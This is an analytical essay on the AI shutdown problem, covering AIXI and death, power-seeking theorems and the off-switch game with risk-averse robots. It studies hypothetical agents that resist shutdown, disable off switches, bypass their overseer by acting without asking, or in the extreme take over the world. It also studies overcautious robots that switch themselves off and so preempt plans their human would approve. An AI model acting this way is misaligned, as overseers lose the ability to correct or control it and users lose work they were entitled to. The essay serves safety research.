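A grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows how much can depend on the reward per step. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, with one blocked square and two exits, worth +1 and −1. It goes in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the best policy for several step rewards:

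| Reward per step | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | generally heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to +1 and risks slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | takes a longer, safer route to +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes no risk of reaching −1, even if it must bump into walls many times |
| above 0 | avoids both exits |

In the top row, two extra steps lose the robot more than the 2 points that separate the exits, so a bad exit nearby can be better than a good one further away. In the bottom row, the robot avoids even the good exit because leaving would stop its rewards. *Exercise 17.10* in AIMA-exercises, a community collection for the textbook, has students recompute the policy in a 3 × 3 version of the world for various values of the reward.

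The robot maximises its average total reward throughout, so none of this behaviour is risk aversion. It looks reckless when each step takes a lot off that total and careful when each step takes off only a little. Gao describes this as more conservative policies under better conditions. We therefore can't infer an agent's attitude to risk from whether it runs towards an exit or keeps well away from one unless we also know its rewards.

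### Agents that seek or avoid death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that death is also worth zero to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, although nobody had chosen that value. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and for technical reasons the probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no further action.

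To value a policy, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results. The missing probability has no reward attached, so it adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to one further step with a reward of 1, and no probability to anything else. The sum is 0.8, the same as if the agent gave the remaining probability of 0.2 to a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though its design doesn't specify that reward.

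Two further theorems concern an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided another action has a nonzero value. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever it has one. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards are in the usual range of 0 to 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0. This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally leaves such an agent's choices unchanged.

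The theorems concern average reward, but they would also hold for a risk-averse agent whose utility always rises with its total reward. Immediate death gives the lowest possible total if no reward is negative, and the highest if no reward is positive. Risk aversion can therefore affect the choice only when the agent's possible totals include both positive and negative values, as in the running example. Mean–variance agents are an exception because they can violate dominance, meaning they can prefer an option that never gives a higher total and sometimes gives a lower one.

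Unlike that agent, AIXI has to learn what its environment is like. Every step it survives is evidence that the environment is safe, and it can never observe evidence of the opposite, because that evidence would be its own death. Suppose an agent starts out assigning equal probability to a safe environment and to one that has a 2% chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 100 steps, it assigns the dangerous environment a probability of 0.98^100/(1 + 0.98^100) ≈ 0.117, and its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 1% to about 0.23%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate tends to zero whatever the true probability is.

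If the agent dies when its overseer presses the off switch, an agent that learns in this way has less and less reason to give up anything to disable the switch, even if it regards shutdown as the worst outcome. But it may go on believing that actions it has never tried would be fatal. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that never jumps off a cliff and so never finds evidence that jumping is safe. Similarly, an agent could remain convinced that some particular act would make its overseer press the switch. Real systems can also learn about shutdown from sources other than their own survival, such as written accounts of other systems.

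Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using a negative reward range as a "tripwire". The agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be difficult. They also warn that nobody can compute what AIXI would do, so the agents people build may behave differently.

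Even an agent whose goal is to be off may fail to switch itself off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses reward with value, so that it treats steps towards a goal as rewarding in themselves. If the human wants it to shut down, the agent gets some reward for taking useful steps towards shutdown, and it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward. Predicting shutdown from a high s would be wrong in this case, because the agent also values the steps towards shutdown, which it can take only while it is running.

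### Shutdown in the power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents shutdown as a terminal state that, like every other state, can have any reward. It then counts the ways of assigning rewards to states that would make the agent avoid shutdown.

If an agent can settle permanently in any one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward stays on. With ten states, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the orders.

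The general theorem takes any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the agent can reach at least one other state in which it could stay, at least as many shuffles favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. If it can reach two or more such states, then for some reward functions more shuffles favour avoiding shutdown than favour shutdown. In Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of alternatives to the "game over" state, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

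Turner and colleagues also measure how much having options is worth. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the terminal state is worth 1/2 on average. If the agent can instead choose which of two states to stay in, its position is worth 2/3 on average, because it picks the one with the higher reward.

In these examples the agent decides where it ends up, so its attitude to risk makes no difference. The count comes out differently if continuing is a gamble it cannot control. Suppose there are four outcomes, with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown leads to one of them, and continuing leads to each of the other three with equal probability. If every payoff is equally likely to be the one for shutdown:

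- A risk-neutral agent prefers shutdown when it pays 3 or 4, which is half the time.
- An agent that considers only the worst case prefers shutdown unless it pays 1, so it does so three quarters of the time.
- An agent that could pick freely among the other three outcomes would choose shutdown only when it pays 4, a quarter of the time.

The agent thus has more reason to resist shutdown when staying on gives it more options to choose from. More possible outcomes outside its control don't add to that reason, and they can make a risk-averse agent more willing to shut down. The theorems apply to environments with chance in them, but only when the options open to an agent that stays on include a copy of the options it would have after shutdown, which an uncontrolled gamble does not provide.

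Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the results from agents that choose optimally to a wide range of decision procedures. Clark describes these as procedures that can take on any of a family of goals. Maximising CARA utility appears to qualify, since the same attitude to risk can be combined with any assignment of payoffs to outcomes. So risk aversion alone doesn't seem to exempt an agent from the theorems.

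Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about how any actual agent will behave by counting shuffles of an agent's values. He imagines an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to every other state. The agent maximises the values it has, so it chooses shutdown, even though most shuffles of those values would make it avoid shutdown. The shuffles matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad himself rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he finds it implausible that he could easily have had the two numbers the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but hardly affects the chance that he would commit one.

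Another of his objections concerns how the modeller chooses the states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value Dreamland much as it values a single shutdown state, but that reply gives up the method of counting states. The objection is strong because the modeller chooses how many states stand for "off", and that number has no obvious connection to how much an agent would mind being off.

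Thorstad also points out that the theorems don't show that agents would seek to disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than that they would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues note several limits to their results. Some shuffles may be more likely than others, designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and the proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite models. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that many goals favour seeking power, and argues that it is more likely to predict what future agents do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

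A later theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, takes training into account. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, sets out the argument. An agent in a situation it never met in training can shut down or go on to other new states, including one to which it can always return. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the returnable state gives a function under which it is not, provided the agent discounts the future little enough. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training constrains the reward function only in the states the agent has visited, and that every function consistent with the training is equally likely. Each function that makes shutdown the best choice then has an equally likely counterpart that does not, and every additional returnable state adds another counterpart.

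Thorstad rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never come across one before. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases. An agent could learn in the same way that it should honour requests to shut down.

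The counting arguments are poor guides to any particular system because they treat the shutdown payoff as a random draw, whereas training shapes it. But Thorstad's reply shows only that training could make the payoff high, not that it does. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as bad.

### When shutdown is itself a gamble

For an agent that cares about the state of the world, the outcome of shutdown may be uncertain, because after it stops, people may do things that are good or bad by its standards. They might abandon its project, hand it to a successor with other aims or complete it themselves. Yet people who hope that a risk-averse agent will accept shutdown usually assume that the outcome is certain.

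*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Elliott Thornley's formal treatment of the problem, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent compares the lottery over what follows if someone presses the button with the lottery over what follows if nobody does. Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that the agent will cause the press if it prefers the first lottery and prevent it if it prefers the second. One assumption amounts to the dominance axiom, which CARA agents satisfy but mean–variance agents can violate.

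Suppose that after shutdown in the running example, the world turns out to be worth +150 or −150 to the agent with equal probability. The average is still 0, but for the CARA agent the certainty equivalent is

−100 × ln((e^(−1.5) + e^(1.5))/2) = −100 × ln(2.352) ≈ −86.

This is far below −6.8, so the agent now prefers to continue. Its attitude to risk is the same one that made it accept a sure 0. The effect on the other rules varies:

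| Rule | Setting | Value of the plan | Value of shutdown followed by ±150 | Choice with a sure 0 | Choice with ±150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 | 0 | continue | continue |
| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | −6.8 | −86 | shutdown | continue |
| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | −11 | −225 | shutdown | continue |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −200 | −150 | shutdown | shutdown |
| CVaR | worst 20% | −50 | −150 | shutdown | continue |
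| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 | −75 | continue | continue |

The agent that judges by its worst 10% of outcomes still chooses shutdown, because losing 150 is better than losing 200. The CARA agent's choice is much more sensitive to uncertainty. If the outcome of shutdown could turn out about 37 better or worse than expected, the agent is indifferent between shutdown and the plan, so it accepts shutdown only if it is fairly confident about what people will do once it is switched off.

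The reversal depends on the agent removing the gamble by staying on. Suppose instead that the world's fortunes vary by the same ±150 whether or not the agent is running, independently of how its plan turns out. That uncertainty lowers the CARA agent's value for both options by the same amount. The plan is then worth about −92 and shutdown −86, so the agent accepts shutdown again. Uncertainty about the future therefore gives a CARA agent a reason to resist only if it believes it could reduce that uncertainty by staying on. An agent with a high opinion of its ability to steer events will believe it could reduce a great deal. The extreme case would be taking over the world to make the future more predictable.

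What happens after shutdown can also make an agent more willing to stop. Suppose Russell's coffee robot has a 0.8 chance of getting its owner coffee if nobody interferes, and a 0.9 chance that the owner will make the coffee after switching it off. If the robot cares only about whether its owner gets coffee, it does better by being switched off, however cautious it is.

None of this affects an agent that cares only about the reward it receives while running. The agents that Martin and colleagues studied give no weight to anything after death, because they receive no further observations or rewards. If shutdown is permanent, it is worth a sure 0 to such an agent however turbulent the world becomes, and the CARA version would accept shutdown in the running example even with the gamble of ±150. The claim that shutdown is the safe option is therefore most secure for agents of this kind.

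An agent trained by reward might come to care about reward itself, or about the things in the world that went along with reward during training. Clark notes Turner's argument that trained policies do not optimise reward. If Turner is right, we cannot infer what shutdown is worth to a system from the reward function its developers used, and we also need to know what the system expects people to do once it is off.

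The off-switch game gives switching off a certain payoff of 0, which ignores that the human's life goes on afterwards. This simplification doesn't change the choice of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) if the human's other outcomes are independent of the robot's action and would be just as uncertain with the robot off. It matters if those outcomes become more uncertain once the robot is switched off.

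## The off-switch game with a risk-averse robot

A random overseer gives an agent no reason to wait for a decision. In the off-switch game the overseer is a human who judges the plan on its merits, so waiting can be the agent's best option. The robot in the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues aims to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain how much utility, U, its proposed action would bring her. It moves first and has three options:

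- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The human knows U, although she can't write down her utility function for the robot. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is

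Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

the average payoff from deferring minus that of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, then Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being above 0 and to U being below 0.

Let G be the robot's average gain, counting every loss as 0, and let L be its average loss, counting every gain as 0. Acting is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth G, because a rational human allows the gains and blocks the losses. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and switching off by G, and its advantage over the better alternative, Δ, is the smaller of the two. In the running example, G = 0.9 × 100 = 90 and L = 0.1 × 200 = 20, so acting is worth 70, deferring is worth 90, and Δ is 20.

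*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Stuart Russell's illustration of the theorem, in which Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, she approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice refuses with probability 0.4, and each refusal prevents an average loss of 20.

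The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain about U. If it knows U exactly, it gains nothing by deferring to a rational human, who would make the same choice, and it risks a worse outcome by deferring to one who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty about what the human prefers and her ability to act on those preferences.

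### A human who never errs

The theorem assumes that the robot maximises its average payoff, but if the human is rational, the result holds without that assumption. Deferring then gives the larger of U and 0, so it never gives less than acting or switching off. Any robot whose decision rule respects dominance therefore values deferring at least as highly as either alternative. Such rules include expected utility with any increasing utility function, CVaR and risk-weighted expected utility.

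Risk aversion can even strengthen the robot's incentive to defer. If Rob has CARA utility with α = 0.01, booking the hotel is worth 5.9 to him and asking first is worth 16.1, so he gains 10.2 by asking, compared with 8 if he were risk-neutral. In the running example, the CARA robot values deferring at 84.1, while its next best option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

"At least as highly" allows ties. In the running example, a robot that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes values deferring at 0, because those are the outcomes in which the human stops a bad plan. It also values switching itself off at 0, so it has no reason to defer, even though deferring would bring it 100 nine times out of ten. If it considered the worst 20%, it would value deferring at 50 and would defer.

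The mean–variance robot can fail to defer because its rule violates dominance. Suppose a plan pays 400 or −400 with equal probability. A rational human would block the loss, so asking gives an equal chance of 400 or 0. A robot with λ = 0.01 ranks that gamble below shutdown, so it switches itself off, although asking could not have left it worse off. In the running example, deferring has an average payoff of 90 and a variance of 900, so the robot asks unless λ is above 0.1. The robot still never bypasses a rational human, because replacing losses with zeros raises the average payoff and cannot raise the variance.

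### A human who sometimes errs

Now suppose the human blocks a good plan with probability ε and lets a bad one through with the same probability, however good or bad the plan is. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL.

Deferring is better than acting if (1 − ε)L > εG, that is, if the losses she prevents outweigh the gains she blocks. This is equivalent to ε < L/(G + L). Deferring is better than switching off if (1 − ε)G > εL, or ε < G/(G + L). For the risk-neutral robot in the running example, these thresholds are 20/110 ≈ 18.2% and 90/110 ≈ 81.8%. Once ε exceeds the lower threshold, the robot stops deferring and acts without asking.

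An expected-utility robot makes the same comparison using utilities, provided that shutdown has utility 0, as it does under CARA. For α = 0.01, G is 0.9 × 0.632 ≈ 0.569 and L is 0.1 × 6.389 ≈ 0.639. Deferring beats acting up to a human error rate of 52.9%, but it beats switching off only up to 47.1%. This robot tolerates a much less reliable human than the risk-neutral one does, and it shuts itself down if the error rate is above 47.1%.

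The other rules need their own calculations. For the robot that considers the worst 10% of outcomes, bad plans that slip through make up a fraction ε of those outcomes and the rest pay 0. Deferring is therefore worth −200ε, which is below 0 for any positive ε. The risk-weighted robot gets at least 0 with probability 1 − 0.1ε and gets 100 with probability 0.9(1 − ε). With r(p) = p², it values deferring at

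−200 + 200 × (1 − 0.1ε)² + 100 × 0.81 × (1 − ε)²,

which falls to 43, the value of acting, at ε ≈ 20.5%. In the table, switching off is worth 0 in every row.

| Rule | Setting | Act | Defer, ε = 0 | Defer, ε = 10% | Defer, ε = 30% | Stops deferring above | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 | 90 | 79 | 57 | 18.2% | acts |
| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | −6.8 | 84.1 | 59.4 | 23.1 | 47.1% | switches itself off |
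| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | −11 | 81 | 56.4 | 14.5 | 38.3% | switches itself off |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −200 | 0 | −20 | −60 | 0% | switches itself off |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 | 81 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 20.5% | acts |

The last column matters more for safety than the threshold. A robot that acts bypasses its overseer, while one that switches itself off is merely useless. Which it does depends on whether it prefers its plan to shutdown. The risk-weighted robot is risk-averse but still prefers its plan, so it bypasses the human almost as soon as the risk-neutral robot does.

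More caution does not always mean more deference. The CARA robot's tolerance for error first rises with α and then falls:

| α | Stops deferring above | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 18% | acts |
| 0.005 | 33% | acts |
| 0.0093 | 50% | is indifferent between the two |
| 0.01 | 47% | switches itself off |
| 0.02 | 13% | switches itself off |
| 0.03 | 2% | switches itself off |

The peak is at the α for which acting and switching off are equally good. G equals L there, so the robot should ask any human who is right more than half the time. No expected-utility robot would go beyond 50%, because the two thresholds always add up to 100%.

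The robot's choice also depends on the shutdown payoff. If being switched off is worth −50 instead of 0, the CARA robot with α = 0.01 stops deferring and acts without asking once the error rate reaches about 33%.

Deference can also reduce the value the human gets. At an error rate of 30%, the CARA robot still asks, and the human gets 57 on average, compared with 70 if it simply acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when a designer makes the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The robot then has a stronger incentive to defer but produces less value. In their simulations, value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

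### Different kinds of error

Real overseers make some mistakes more often than others. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. They show that the robot's choice in this model depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action, the average value of a bad one, the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is good, and the same probability when it is bad.

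Suppose the human wrongly blocks a good plan with probability v and misses a bad one with probability m. In the running example, deferring is worth 90(1 − v) − 20m to a risk-neutral robot, so it defers if 90v + 20m < 20. If the human never blocked a good plan, the robot would defer to her even if she missed nearly every bad one. But if she caught every bad plan and blocked more than 22% of good ones, it would act without asking her.

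The CARA robot defers if 0.569(1 − v) > 0.639m. If the human never misses a bad plan (m = 0), it defers even if she blocks most of the good ones. If she never blocks a good plan (v = 0), it defers as long as she misses fewer than 89% of the bad ones. The CARA robot therefore stops deferring only when the human misses too many bad plans, whereas the risk-neutral robot stops mainly because of unwarranted vetoes. An overseer who vetoes when in doubt is more likely to keep the cooperation of a risk-averse robot.

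Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as a rational player who wants to minimise utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this assumption counterintuitive. It is psychologically odd, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because a human with only two options minimises utility by choosing the wrong one. A more serious restriction is that the formula multiplies error rates by average payoffs, so it is exact only if the human is as likely to err about a slightly bad action as about a disastrous one.

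Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that restriction in their own model of human error. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her answers approach coin flips. For any β in between, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

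Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess and π′ is the slope of π. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if she overruled it at random. The first is larger the more closely her decisions track U and the less certain the robot is.

The two payoffs in the running example aren't normally distributed, but we can compute the robot's choice directly. The risk-neutral robot defers until β is about 75, when the human blocks the good plan 21% of the time and fails to block the bad one 6% of the time. The CARA robot defers until β is about 1,300, when those error rates are 48% and 46%. It tolerates this much error partly because the mistake it most needs her to avoid is allowing the bad plan, and she makes that mistake less often because more is at stake.

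Deferring to a human isn't always the right choice for a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car should be fairly sure of what it's supposed to do and the toddler could hardly recognise a problem with its driving.

### Misleading signals

In Neth's version of the hotel example, Rob is much more confident. He thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always matches her preference. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, Rob does better by booking without asking when ε is above about 1.2%. This matches the general threshold L/(G + L), which is 0.5/41 ≈ 1.2% with G = 40.5 and L = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

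Neth argues that errors of this size are realistic. Rob might mishear Alice, and she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Any positive error rate, not just 1.2%, would make Rob stop asking if he were confident enough in his belief. If designers tried to build Rob to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, he would have a poor model of human psychology, which would handicap him in many other tasks.

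Risk aversion helps little. With CARA utility and α = 0.01, Rob stops asking and books on his own at an error rate of 1.7%. Even with α = 0.05, he does so at 4.1%. The worst he expects is a loss of 10, so risk aversion gives him little reason to ask. In the running example, the same α of 0.01 raised the threshold from 18% to 47% because the robot thought it might lose 200.

Caution therefore protects the human only against dangers that the robot already recognises as possible. Neth considers a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking. A cautious robot would do the same if its prior beliefs assigned zero probability to people hating an orange sky. Neth points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but specifying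 the right prior may be just as hard.

Deferring also differs from learning what the human thinks, because a robot that defers must accept the answer, while one that only listens can ignore it. In the running example with ε = 30%, the human rejects the plan 34% of the time, and in 79% of those cases the plan was good. After a rejection, the risk-neutral robot would still value the plan at 38 and prefer to go ahead, while the CARA robot would value it at about −60 and accept the decision. Neth also argues that some agents may not value learning.

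### When the human and the robot differ about risk

So far the human has known what the plan is worth. Suppose instead that she knows only what the robot knows, that the plan is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Her decision depends on her own attitude to risk. If she is risk-neutral, she approves the plan because its expected value is 70.

The CARA robot with α = 0.01 gains nothing by asking her. It knows she will say yes, so deferring and acting are both worth −6.8 to it. It shuts itself down instead, and she loses a plan she would have approved. The robot is not resisting oversight, but it has in effect vetoed her decision before she could make it.

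The opposite mismatch, where the robot is less risk-averse than the human, is more dangerous. If the human has CARA utility with α = 0.01 and the robot is risk-neutral, the human would reject the plan. Asking is then worth 0 to the robot and acting is worth 70, so it acts without asking. The risk-weighted robot, which values the plan at 43, would also act without asking. A risk-averse robot can therefore have a reason to bypass a more risk-averse overseer.

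Both results assume that the human learns nothing more before she decides. If the risk-neutral human approves by default but sometimes notices that a plan is bad, she blocks some bad plans and no good ones. As calculated above, the CARA robot asks such a human unless she would miss more than 89% of bad plans, so an 11% chance of noticing a bad plan is enough to make the robot ask instead of shutting down.

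*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses where a robot's attitude to risk should come from. It describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are each choosing between an exciting restaurant and a mediocre one. Both value the exciting restaurant more than twice as much, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at it. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their rankings and the probabilities could not choose well for both.

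Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two models. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" has a risk attitude that its developers set or tightly constrain. A perfect proxy would remove the mismatch in both examples above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot is close to a proxy if U reflects how the human feels about risk, because maximising her expected utility then means taking the risks she would take.

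Tools are the more likely source of mismatch, and developers would have to choose whether to err toward too much caution or too little. A tool that is more cautious than its users will sometimes refuse work they would have approved, while a less cautious one may have a reason to avoid asking them. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite robust evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations, so a risk-neutral tool would often be less cautious than the person overseeing it. They also warn that a proxy for a reckless user could endanger others.

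### Overseers who know less than the robot

A robot may have information that its overseer lacks. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The human operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is hazardous. A safe retrieval is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

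The operator expects a positive result, so she would let the plan go ahead even if the robot asked her. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack topples. This failure doesn't occur if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. She then infers from the request that the plan is bad, and she stops it. Tong shows that repeated interaction can lead to this understanding, either because the operator learns from past outcomes or because the robot uses its requests as signals.

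Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also switch itself off, as in the original game, it would do so regardless of its attitude to risk, because it knows that the plan is worth −840. The operator's attitude matters more. Tong's reward function is meant to include her feelings about risk, but if we treat the figures as plain payoffs, she would reject the plan under CARA utility with α above about 0.00025, which is only mild caution for stakes of up to 1,000. If the robot expected her to refuse, it would ask about the hazardous retrieval, because losing 100 from a refusal is better than losing 840. A slightly more cautious operator could therefore have prevented the accident without knowing about the bracket. She would still get the safe retrievals, because a robot that knows its plan is safe goes ahead without asking, which gives her no chance to override it.

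Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study the case in which each side has some information that the other lacks. A human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is in a legacy or a modern form. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

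| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human answers as before, and the overall average rises to 7/4. So the assistant has a reason to bypass the human even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its payoffs.

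The second arrangement dominates the first, in which the assistant always asks, because it yields 3 instead of 0 when legacy code meets version 1.0 and the same payoff in the other three cases. Any robot that respects dominance therefore prefers the second, however cautious it is, if the human's answers stay the same. A very cautious pair, with CARA utility and α above about 0.61, would choose a third arrangement. The assistant would switch itself off when it has legacy code, to avoid the possible loss of 1, and still ask about modern code.

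Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human has all the relevant information the assistant has, the pair can achieve the best possible payoff with the assistant always deferring. If the assistant has all the relevant information the human has, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In one example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

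This happens because the human can learn something from being asked. When the assistant in the first example asks only about modern code, the human could infer from the request which code it has. When either side has more information, the two can divide the decisions in new ways, and the best division may involve less asking. Garber and colleagues find similar effects even when the human ignores what a request implies. But if the assistant can describe everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best arrangements.

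In the original game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. Clark treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) derives the off-switch game as a special case of a longer interaction in which the AI allows oversight because of the rewards it has learned. Such an AI could defer without being uncertain about the human's preferences.

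Benavoli and colleagues instead model how the robot acquires its uncertainty. The human first sends it a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers, and the robot estimates her utility function from them. It then proposes something new and decides whether to defer. If the human is rational, deferring is always among the robot's best options. If she sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then not always. When communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, because it already knows what she would answer.

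In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only its single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the human. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, and rough approximations of that uncertainty worked nearly as well as precise ones.

Risk aversion could not have changed the first robot's behaviour. If a robot replaces the plan in the running example with its average, it treats the plan as a sure 70 and acts, however large its α is. A robot can be cautious only about uncertainty that it represents, so a designer who relies on risk aversion to make a robot defer must also make sure that it doesn't reduce its beliefs to a single estimate.

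The way developers collect people's preferences can also make an overseer look less reliable than she is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people comparing two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. They may choose at random and later reverse the choice, which a robot would interpret as error. Its estimate of ε could then rise above the point where it stops deferring. Benavoli et al. propose letting people report that they can't compare two options, so that the robot can distinguish an undecided human from a mistaken one.

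## Whether a risk-averse agent wants the overseer's information

An agent that defers has to accept the overseer's answer. Suppose instead that it can hear her opinion of the plan without giving anything up, and then do as it likes. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by listening, since it can ignore what she says. But some risk-averse agents that don't maximise expected utility would rather not hear her opinion.

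### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Let m stand for a message the agent might receive, a for an action open to it, and EU for expected utility. Then

Σ P(m) × max_a EU(a | m) ≥ max_a EU(a),

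where the sum runs over all possible messages. The left side is the value of listening and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing at once.

To see why, let a* be the agent's best action without a message. The agent can still choose a* after any message, so the action it picks has at least as high an expected utility, given that message, as a* does. Averaging over the messages gives the inequality. Listening is strictly better if there is some chance that the message will make another action better than a*.

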